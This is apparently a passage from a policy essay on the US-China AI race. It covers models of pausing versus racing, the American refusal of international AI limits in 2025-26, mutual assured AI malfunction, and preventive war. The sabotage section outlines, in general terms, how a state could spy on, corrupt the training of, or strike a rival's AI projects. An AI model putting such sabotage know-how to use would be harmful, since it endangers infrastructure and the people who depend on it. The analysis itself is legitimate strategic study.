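The table also qualifies the claim that near-parity is worst, because a slight lead may be more dangerous than none. A joint pause needs the lowest *C* when the states are exactly level, but the range in which only a race is stable is widest at a gap of about 0.13. At that gap, the follower is far enough behind to gamble but still too close for the leader to ignore.

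The models also differ in what a truce does to the lead. Cancelling a footrace takes the prize away from the runner in front, so a runner with a big lead refuses. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader keeps its 88 per cent chance of victory when both sides pause, so it has little reason to object. An American government could accept an agreement that slowed both countries equally much more readily than one that let China catch up. The follower has more reason to object to a pause, as Brezhnev showed when he refused to halt Soviet tests in 1973.

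A leader might be able to persuade a follower not to pursue one dangerous technology by sharing some of its own discoveries, a bargain that Stafford and Trager (2022) model in *The IAEA Solution*. When the rewards of supremacy are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is moderate. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, as summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, finds that a wider gap lowers the danger between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. A leader that widens its lead to make itself safer may therefore give a desperate rival a reason to take dangerous risks.

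### Assumed payoffs and perceived risks

None of these models measures the quantities that decide its result. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, for example, gives readers sliders to enter their own estimates of doom. Adding a danger to a model can also change the game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

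The capability gap is especially hard to estimate. In the table, when *C* is 2, a gap of 0.1 results in a race and a gap of 0.2 results in the leader pausing alone. China is thought to be six or seven months behind, but nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units, so an American president cannot use the model to determine which row applies.

Governments also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk and from what their rivals perceive. Suppose the two states are level, and Washington puts *C* at 10 while Beijing puts it at 1. With the same values of *W* and *σ* as before, Washington should pause whatever Beijing does, and Beijing should race whatever Washington does. The American chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent, although each government has chosen correctly given its own estimate of *C*. Persuading the rival that the danger is real could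 therefore help the leader as much as inspecting the rival's data centres.

Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving towards restraint. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, as well as opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. This evidence mostly shows what researchers and the public believed, or what governments were willing to say. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, both states should pause at any gap if *C* is above about 9, and anyone who considers human extinction a likely result of losing control would probably set *C* far higher. Yet neither government has paused, perhaps because officials think a catastrophe much less likely than 15 per cent, or because they are responding to pressures the model leaves out, such as the next election.

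## The American refusal of international AI limits, 2025–2026

In the models, a leader's best choice depends on how it weighs defeat by a rival against a loss of control. Since early 2025, the Trump administration has publicly chosen to refuse international limits on AI. Statements by the president, his advisers and sympathetic think-tank authors together make a fairly complete argument for this choice, though no official has set out the whole case in one place.

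### How the refusal widened

The United States used to join international statements on AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several. Trump's first administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019. Under Joe Biden, the United States backed the Bletchley Declaration and led work on a UN General Assembly resolution. None of these limited how fast American companies could develop AI.

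At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, as Dodge and Hochberg recount in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). The United States then declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration complained that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party was gaining influence over them.

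Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, addressed the Security Council in September 2025. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, he rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI and called existential risk one of several "ideological fixations" that stood in the way of progress. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued instead that AI governance should be local, because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and that other countries could protect their independence by running American technology under their own control.

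Kratsios was mainly refusing rules from the United Nations. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for slower development, and leaders of more than 20 countries had urged binding safety measures, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. In his 22 September speech, Trump compared their warnings to warnings about climate change, which he wrongly calls a hoax. He said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, as Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*.

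Trump repeated the refusal on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders chaired by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. But he also said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He sounded a little more worried than Kratsios had a year earlier, although the refusal had become broader.

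### The argument as a whole

In its strongest form, the case for refusing limits has five premises.

1. The state that leads in AI will win the wider contest for wealth and military power.
2. Rivals that are behind favour limits that help them catch up.
3. The United States cannot check whether China is keeping to a limit.
4. A treaty binds an open society more tightly than a closed one.
5. American law enforcement and American companies can handle the dangers of AI without foreign help.

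If all five are true, an international limit would put the most important contest of the century at risk, in exchange for safety that the United States could provide for itself. The fullest published version is Dodge and Hochberg's article for the National Institute for Public Policy, though they say little about domestic law. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the middle section from ideas that one of them had developed in conversation with it.)

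### Does the leader in AI win everything?

Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins AI "wins". On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China won the AI race there would be "no day after tomorrow" and the American defence budget would not matter, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Taken literally, Bessent's claim means that AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep that position.

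The idea depends largely on AI speeding up AI research. If capabilities double every six months, a state with a six-month lead has systems twice as capable as its rival's. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes its systems 64 times as capable. The state could use some of that advantage immediately, because a cyberattack doesn't require a new factory. Dodge and Hochberg point to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser in the spring of 2026.

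Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more of its factories. A drone fleet needs minerals, assembly lines and trained crews as well as software. If the leader gets the software for a new drone six months before its rival but needs 24 months to build a fleet, while the rival needs only 18, both will have their fleets on the same day. A rival with nuclear missiles on submarines could still threaten to retaliate unless the leader's AI could find every submarine.

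Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share this doubt in *Against racing to AGI*. They find it questionable that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers, so they think winning is worth less than supporters of racing believe. They also think the drawbacks are greater, because racing makes catastrophe more likely, partly by making nuclear deterrence less stable, and gives safety research less chance to work. They propose international cooperation instead, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, and expect it to bring most of the benefits of racing at much less risk. It follows that even a state that cares only about its own interests should not race.

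A supporter of racing can reply that Bessent need not be certain, because even a 10 per cent chance of permanent Chinese domination would justify great efforts to prevent it. That seems right, but the same reasoning applies to a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI, a risk Kratsios dismisses as ideology. The two dangers are also connected. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to sweep aside armies, factories and alliances, we should assume that the United States would still control it. A slower, more limited AI would be easier to control, but also less likely to settle the contest between the two countries. Bauschard does not want the United States to stop while China continues. He wants it to keep enough capability to deter attack, a much more modest aim than dominance.

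American officials do not always act as if the lead decided everything. On the day of his warning, Bessent also said that China could never overtake the United States because its companies only copy American models, according to El Comercio's *No habrá un pasado mañana si China gana la carrera*. Woodhouse points out in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* that David Sacks, one of Trump's main AI advisers, expects the United States to lose first place in the world if it loses the AI race, yet wants to let Nvidia sell China all but its latest generation of chips. Nvidia argues that such sales build an American ecosystem in China. Bessent and Sacks may both think that the lead is valuable but fairly safe. If so, a modest limit would harm the United States less than their warnings suggest.

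### What rivals want from limits

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat and because it knows that it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, likewise argues that an American slowdown would help China. He thinks China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

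Some Chinese proposals would help China catch up. At the Security Council in 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called on states to "eliminate artificially imposed technological barriers", according to the United Nations transcript. CSIS reads this as a reference to American export controls. Dodge and Hochberg warn that when the United States and others shared civilian nuclear technology under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, some of the equipment and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

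But sharing technology is different from limiting it. Sacks has said that China "already rejected" slowing down, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A country that wanted a slowdown to catch up would presumably have shown more interest. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that an account linked to China's state broadcaster warned before the September talks that the United States might use AI safety to contain China. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse any deal on pace that leaves it permanently second. Each side therefore suspects that a limit would favour the other, and they cannot both be right about how it would affect the lead.

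How a limit affects the American lead depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a speed limit makes both countries halve their pace. China would then need 12 months instead of six to reach today's American level, so the lead would last longer. A ceiling on capability would shorten the lead, because the United States would have to stop there while China could catch up. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is good against a ceiling, but it works against a speed limit only if China cheats, and they do assume that China would speed up while others slowed down.

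Refusal can help China too. CSIS argues that the American withdrawal has left a gap that China seems ready to fill, and in July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to respond to a future AI disaster. The administration reasonably answers that rules made without the leading country will not achieve much, and CSIS agrees that the American refusal makes the United Nations talks less relevant. But rules that do little to slow AI can still determine which technical standards other countries adopt, and the administration says it wants those standards to be American.

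### "We can't verify"

Sacks put the problem of cheating most clearly on Fox News in September 2026, when he warned against handing China "the whole ball game". He contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when the United States could check what the Soviet Union was doing. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said.

Dodge and Hochberg explain why AI might be harder to inspect than missiles. The same model can write a legal brief or help with a hacking campaign without any change to the building it runs in. They think companies' need to protect their models also rules out effective checks. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between monitoring and secrecy supports the same conclusion.

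Sacks's history is too simple, because the United States could not always verify Soviet promises either. It could do so only once satellites had improved and negotiators had chosen to limit things that satellites could see. What a model does in the afternoon may be impossible to monitor, but a limit could apply instead to very large data centres. (Whether inspectors could reliably check the work inside them is a separate technical question.)

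Verification also does not have to be perfect. Suppose the United States leads by six months, both countries agree to develop AI at half speed, and China secretly continues at full speed. China gains half a month every month and draws level after a year. If American intelligence discovers this after four months, the lead has shrunk to four months. Wagman (2026) similarly thinks, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

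The United States would still have to act on any violations it found. Dodge and Hochberg recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. This objection is stronger than the claim that nobody could detect cheating, because better instruments would not solve the problem. The problem may be less serious in AI, where the first response to a violation could be to speed up development again. American companies would be keen to do that, whereas democratic governments in the 1930s had to persuade reluctant voters to rearm.

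Dodge and Hochberg instead propose that the United States deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to American computing power. They admit that smugglers and users of cloud services get around the present controls. A government that could track chips well enough to close those routes would also know more about what was inside Chinese data centres, which would make a treaty easier to verify. Still, the best reason to prefer export controls to an agreement is probably that the United States would keep developing AI at full speed even if China evaded the controls, whereas under a treaty that China evaded, it would not.

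They also cite estimates that these hardware advantages will last only five to ten years. If China had its own supply of advanced chips, it would have less reason to make concessions, just as the Soviet Union did once it could build missiles with multiple warheads. The period when export controls work best may therefore also be the best time to negotiate.

### Open and closed societies

American courts enforce treaties that the country has put into law, and American companies would broadly obey them. Dodge and Hochberg expect the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies would not. Their examples of states breaking agreements are Germany after Versailles and the Soviet Union in nuclear arms control. The Soviet biological weapons programme may be a better example, since it expanded after the United States had closed its own weapons plants. They add that a state that keeps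 an agreement learns less about the restricted weapons than one that secretly keeps developing them.

Outsiders also lack information they would need about Chinese AI companies. The Korea Times, citing figures from the research group Concordia AI, reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year.

Openness helps the United States in negotiations. Journalists, courts and unhappy employees make it likely that a secret American violation will become public, as the CIA's forbidden stock of toxins did in 1975. That makes American promises more believable, which helps a leading state whose rival fears it will later break its word. An open society can still leave a treaty legally, as the United States did when George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

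Beijing does not assume that American rules bind American companies. The same state-linked account that warned of containment wanted the United States to show first that its safety rules worked on its own AI developers, but the United States has few such rules. The difference between the two systems is a good reason to ask for more intrusive checks in China than an open country would need, but it justifies refusing every limit only if China would never accept such checks.

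### Can American law handle the dangers?

In his United Nations speech, Trump said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in" if necessary, according to RedState (2026). Sacks relies more on companies. On 13 September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He said they needed nobody's permission and already had a commercial motive, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous product liability claims. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints much of his post.

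The US government has shown that it can act quickly to slow the release of American models without a treaty or a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. Dodge and Hochberg criticise the letter as vague and think it set a standard that no advanced model could meet.

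Other domestic measures are weaker. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which he called "morally binding". The signatories state that they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government, points out that government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody could ever prove a breach. The companies say they will do only one thing, which is to meet regularly.

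Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent accidents whose damage would exceed what the company is worth. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion. Victims could recover at most a tenth of the damage, so the company has much less reason to prevent the accident than the public does. If people lost control of AI, there might be no court to sue in.

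American law also cannot make Chinese laboratories take precautions. Sinocism's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* lists risks that neither country can fully guard against alone, including AI-assisted biological catastrophe and uncontrolled autonomous systems. Sacks believes that Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies at the frontier, which would put all the most dangerous models within reach of American law for now. But if China is six or seven months behind, it will have models as capable as today's American ones in about that time. Domestic law may be enough for crimes and accidents that start in the United States, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement on dangers that could start in either country.

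Sacks's advice is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's. If the two companies really are the frontier, a slowdown by both would be an American slowdown, which Bessent says the country cannot risk.

### Letting the rival set the pace

"We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. On that reasoning, the American government has already let China shape its strategy. It has accepted a minimum speed of AI development that depends on what Chinese companies do, even though it refused a limit that it would have helped to write.

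Some Chinese commentators reason in the same way. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said that China would never allow any country to dominate AI, and that this was why it was so committed to pushing ahead. Suppose each country's speed is the speed it would choose if it had no rival, plus half of its rival's speed. If the United States would choose 4 on its own and China would choose 3, their speeds *u* and *c* are

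$$u = 4 + 0.5c \qquad\qquad c = 3 + 0.5u$$

The United States reaches a speed of about 7.3 and China 6.7. Almost half of the American speed is a reaction to China. If both governments stopped reacting to each other, their speeds would fall to 4 and 3, and the American margin would rise from 0.7 to 1. The numbers are invented, and the margin could shrink instead if one country reacted much more strongly than the other. But they show how a leader can race hard to protect its lead and end up with a smaller speed advantage than it would have had without a race.

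Defenders of the policy can fairly say that taking account of a rival, as every government does, is not the same as obeying it. The United States can change its own pace at any time, but under a treaty it would have to get China's agreement to a change or withdraw. In that sense Bessent has accepted no external constraint, though he has given up some of his freedom to choose a speed on its merits. A rival could exploit this by exaggerating its progress, as Khrushchev did with his missiles, and provoke the United States into taking risks it would otherwise have avoided.

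Bessent says the United States cannot pause because China will not, which implies that it could pause if China did, though he does not draw that conclusion. A government that believed this would want to find out what China would accept and what evidence would prove that it had stopped. Trump also warns that regulation could let China overtake the United States, as the Associated Press reports, and he does not want to stifle a source of enormous growth. His concern about growth would still apply if China gave up AI, so a reliable way to catch Chinese cheating would help only with his concern about being overtaken.

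### The coordination that Washington accepts

The administration does coordinate with other governments on AI when they do not ask it to slow development. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains for AI. Kratsios has offered other countries help with buying American AI and has started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

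The United States has even accepted some coordination with China. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge. These sensible precautions address the "speculative risks" that Kratsios had told governments in New Delhi not to focus on.

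None of this limits what either country may build. An incident channel works only if a government chooses to use it, and each side can ignore the other's advice on testing. The Korea Times argues that this level of ambition is about right. If each government can see what the other fears and how it is responding, suspicion is less likely to become an excuse for recklessness. Shared testing methods could also make a later agreement easier to check, whether or not the administration intends that.

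Bessent told CNBC that he did not think there would be any AI talks with China if China were in the lead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". So he accepts that a lead gives the United States bargaining power, which it would lose if China overtook it. Dodge and Hochberg would use the lead to deny China technology, and Bessent would use it to spread American practices, but none of them proposes to trade any of it for a limit on China.

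## The threat of sabotage as a limit on the leader

The United States could face an outside limit on its AI development even if it refuses to sign a treaty, because its rivals could try to impose one by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the US-based Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI company Scale AI, argues that rivals would sabotage any state that came close to building superintelligence. It calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other.

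### How mutual assured AI malfunction would work

Hendrycks and colleagues start from much the same premise as *The Manhattan Trap*, that superintelligence could give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Rival states would also suffer if the AI escaped its makers' control. These rivals would therefore want to stop the project early, whether they expected it to succeed or to go wrong.

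Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argue that rivals have the means to sabotage a leading state's AI projects. The largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile, and most AI companies guard their secrets poorly. A rival could begin by spying on a project. It could then secretly corrupt the training of a model, openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building or threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected such sabotage would have less reason to try for a monopoly.

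The threat works only while AI projects stay visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke an attack and how the attacks would escalate. They also want governments to avoid fortifying data centres so heavily that a rival panics, and compare this with the ABM Treaty, which left each superpower open to the other's missiles.

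That comparison is weaker than it looks, because an exposed data centre makes a first strike more useful, while the treaty made one less useful. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 essay for the American think tank RAND, Mazarr similarly argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making first strikes a standing policy.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that states could not rely on retaliation or on knowing who had attacked them, as they can under nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage needs neither, because its purpose is to stop a project rather than to punish an attack. They think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer parallel than nuclear deterrence. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

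### Could a rival see the danger in time?

It is hard to tell what an AI is doing inside a data centre, which would hamper sabotage as well as a treaty. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Sudden advances could surprise a rival, or a false alarm could set off an attack.

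Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make a race dangerous even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They propose to improve visibility with checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. These would help, but they need the leader's consent. If the threat of sabotage depends on them, the leader can weaken it by refusing, and rivals then have to rely on their spies.

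The red line is also hard to draw. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company could move from AI-assisted to fully autonomous research by removing one human approval after another, and even its own staff might disagree about when it had crossed the line.

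The speed of the recursion matters even more. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice a recursion and prepare an attack. A recursion that takes three weeks would finish before the attack, while one that takes three years would give a rival six months behind time to start its own, and the lead may never become decisive. The threat is most useful between these extremes, when the leader is moving fast enough to frighten its rival but slowly enough for the rival to detect the recursion and attack before it finishes.

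Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through many small steps at different times in different fields. If so, no single moment would justify an attack, though he accepts that a government expecting a sudden leap might still attack.

### Would sabotage stop the leader?

The threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the state loses the project whether it gives it up or goes ahead and suffers sabotage.

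Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and that giving up is worth nothing. If sabotage destroys only the project, the state should race however small its chance of finishing. If sabotage also does 10 worth of damage elsewhere, the state should race if its chance is above about 9 per cent. It needs a better than even chance only when the extra damage reaches 100. To deter a determined leader, rivals would have to threaten much more than its computers, which makes the threat more dangerous to carry out.

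Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. The threat of sabotage could discourage a state from using the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and force it to spend money on protection. If the state fortified its project and ignored every warning, its rivals would also learn that it was hostile. This defence is reasonable, but it makes MAIM a weaker limit than a threat nobody would dare to defy, because a leader facing higher costs and delays may still reach its goal.

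Delay alone could still matter a great deal. If the United States is six months ahead, an attack that sets it back six months lets China catch up, unless the United States does the same to China. It probably would, and both countries might then end up with slower AI programmes and a much worse relationship.

Escalation is the most serious objection. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to destroy the other's AI program isn't credible. Smaller attacks are easier, but he and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's progress so anxiously that it could misread what it sees.

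Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and that their proposals would reduce it by making each side's reactions more predictable. They are right that states could attack AI projects without any doctrine, but a doctrine also changes what governments prepare for. A state that plans to sabotage power supplies has reason to plant malicious software in its rival's grid years in advance, and the rival may then mistake an ordinary failure for the start of an attack.

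Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. The strikes show that a much weaker state can hit American companies' data centres abroad, but they are weak evidence about whether China would bomb data centres in Virginia to stop a training run.

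### How likely is a preventive war?

Researchers disagree sharply about how likely states are to fight to stop a rival's AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and a RAND group led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. The RAND group concluded in 2025 that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

A simple inequality helps to explain the dispute. Let *p* be the chance, in the follower's eyes, that the leader will use AI to destroy its independence, and *V* what the follower would then lose. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *c* the cost of attacking, including the leader's response. The follower gains by attacking if

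$$s\,p\,V > c$$

Patell and Guest's own model is the case where *s* is 1. Suppose *V* is 100. If the follower would lose 20 by attacking and the attack was sure to work, it should attack when *p* is above 20 per cent. If the attack would work only half the time, *p* has to be above 40 per cent. If the attack would still work only half the time but the follower would lose 60, because attacking might start a nuclear war, it should not attack even if it was certain that the leader meant to crush it.

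The papers collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) differ on most of these quantities. James Fearon, known for his work on the commitment problem, argues that *p* should be low because nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need a hugely complex operation to work the first time, without a realistic test, against a defender that could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. Nuclear weapons also make *c* high for anyone who attacks first.

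Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worries more about what governments will believe. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel that it had to strike at once, even if Fearon was right about the technology. Karl Mueller of RAND agrees that beliefs matter more than the true state of the technology. But he stresses that a frightened government will attack only if it also decides that force will improve its position.

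China may have little wish to sabotage American AI development. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States build the technology first, steal or copy the results, and use them more effectively. An attack would then destroy the research China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a powerful AI built by a private company. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, without an approaching moment of strategic defeat.

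*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to watch American AI closely and with some success, because American security is weak. It adds that an AI that escaped American control could disempower China as surely as a hostile American government could. China would therefore have reason to fear American AI even if it fully trusted American intentions. However, influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans about large language models, the basis of most current AI.

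Much of the disagreement is about what kind of attack to expect. A missile strike is expensive, but a hidden flaw in a rival's software might cost the attacker almost nothing. If *c* is 1 and the attack has only a 20 per cent chance of working, it is worth trying when *p* is above 5 per cent. Mueller likewise argues that a cheap attack can tempt a state even when it will probably fail. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore more persuasive about quiet sabotage than about open strikes, and an American government should probably expect persistent minor sabotage more than war.

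### Hardening the target

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into defence, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. In the inequality, defence lowers *s*, threats of retaliation raise *c*, and reassurance lowers *p*.

RAND researchers have mostly argued for defence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They aim neither to win the race nor to slow it. Mazarr would also disperse and conceal parts of the industry, keep the United States from falling decisively behind, and have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

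This advice conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Hardening protects the leader once it is complete and would make theft more difficult. But it takes years, and a rival that sees its chance to intervene disappearing may act before the work is done. If the rival has no serious fear of conquest, hardening is prudent. The more it fears conquest, the more the leader needs to reassure it while hardening is under way.

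CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten American survival, because American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Its approach, which it calls "restraint", combines fewer military commitments abroad with more investment at home, including lighter regulation of AI companies. If its argument about nuclear weapons is sound, China should also have less reason to fear American AI, although China has the smaller arsenal.

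### Four ways to make a promise believable

Patell and Guest use "restraint" in yet another sense. They ask how the United States could show that it would not "trample" its rivals, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. Their strategy limits how the United States would use powerful AI but leaves it free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

Anyone can promise good behaviour, so a promise means more when it costs something. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal.

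| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | The gain from breaking it may be larger |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending heavily on research into AI that obeys its rules | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that research year after year | An aggressive government would pay too |
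| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Placing valuable assets with a third party | The deposit may be too small |

Sunk and instalment costs work badly as signals because they don't alter the choice the United States would face once it was dominant. A peaceful government wants to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive one wants to avoid it even more, because it expects to rule afterwards. It would bear any costs that a peaceful government would, so a rival can't use them to tell which kind of government it faces.

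### Why a public pledge may fail

Suppose an American president publicly promises never to use AI against another country's sovereignty. Suppose also that the trust the United States would lose at home and abroad by breaking the promise is worth 30 points. Today an aggressive government would gain perhaps 10 points by coercing China, so it would keep the promise. After a breakthrough in AI, it might gain 100 points, so it would break the promise.

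Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It is the same commitment problem, but AI makes it worse because the penalty for breaking a promise may shrink as the temptation to break it grows. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States benefited.

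An aggressive government therefore loses nothing by making the pledge and waiting. If China put the chance of facing such a government at 40 per cent before the speech, it should still put it at 40 per cent afterwards. With a *V* of 100, a *c* of 20 and an attack that is sure to work, China's threshold for attacking is 20 per cent, so the pledge does not prevent a war.

Even if China is sure that the present government is sincere, it may see a 25 per cent chance that a later government, or the same people once they have such power, would be aggressive. That probability is also above the threshold. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. It matters most when a promise depends on the character of those who made it. A penalty of more than 100 would also restrain an aggressive successor, so China would not need to worry about who won the next election.

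Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain about the technology. Suppose China puts the chance that AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage at 50 per cent, the chance that the United States will get it first at 60 per cent, and the chance that it would then trample China at 80 per cent. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 24 per cent. Measures that cut the chance of trampling to 60 per cent bring *p* down to 18 per cent, just below the threshold. China doesn't have to trust the United States much for the war to become a bad choice, and if it expects to catch up in a few years, the reassurance only has to last until then.

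A speech would rarely achieve even that, so Patell and Guest would combine it with changes in American institutions. Congress could require consultation before any first strike and earlier notice of covert operations, so that a president would have to persuade more people. The Defense Department could let more members of Congress see its secret programmes for weapons developed with AI. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But some of these steps could alarm a rival, which might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

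### Deposits and locked weapons

A deposit could create a larger penalty than a pledge would. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. To avoid the loss, the United States would have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time. However, a deposit that looks large today could be trivial to an economy that AI had made many times richer. The host would also have to protect the chips from everyone else, and the Iranian strikes in the Gulf suggest this could be difficult.

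A stronger approach is for the United States to remove its own option to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that could not design decisive weapons, or that would refuse to do so even on government orders. It might also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. If a rival were certain that the guarantee would hold, it would have no reason to worry about who governed the United States.

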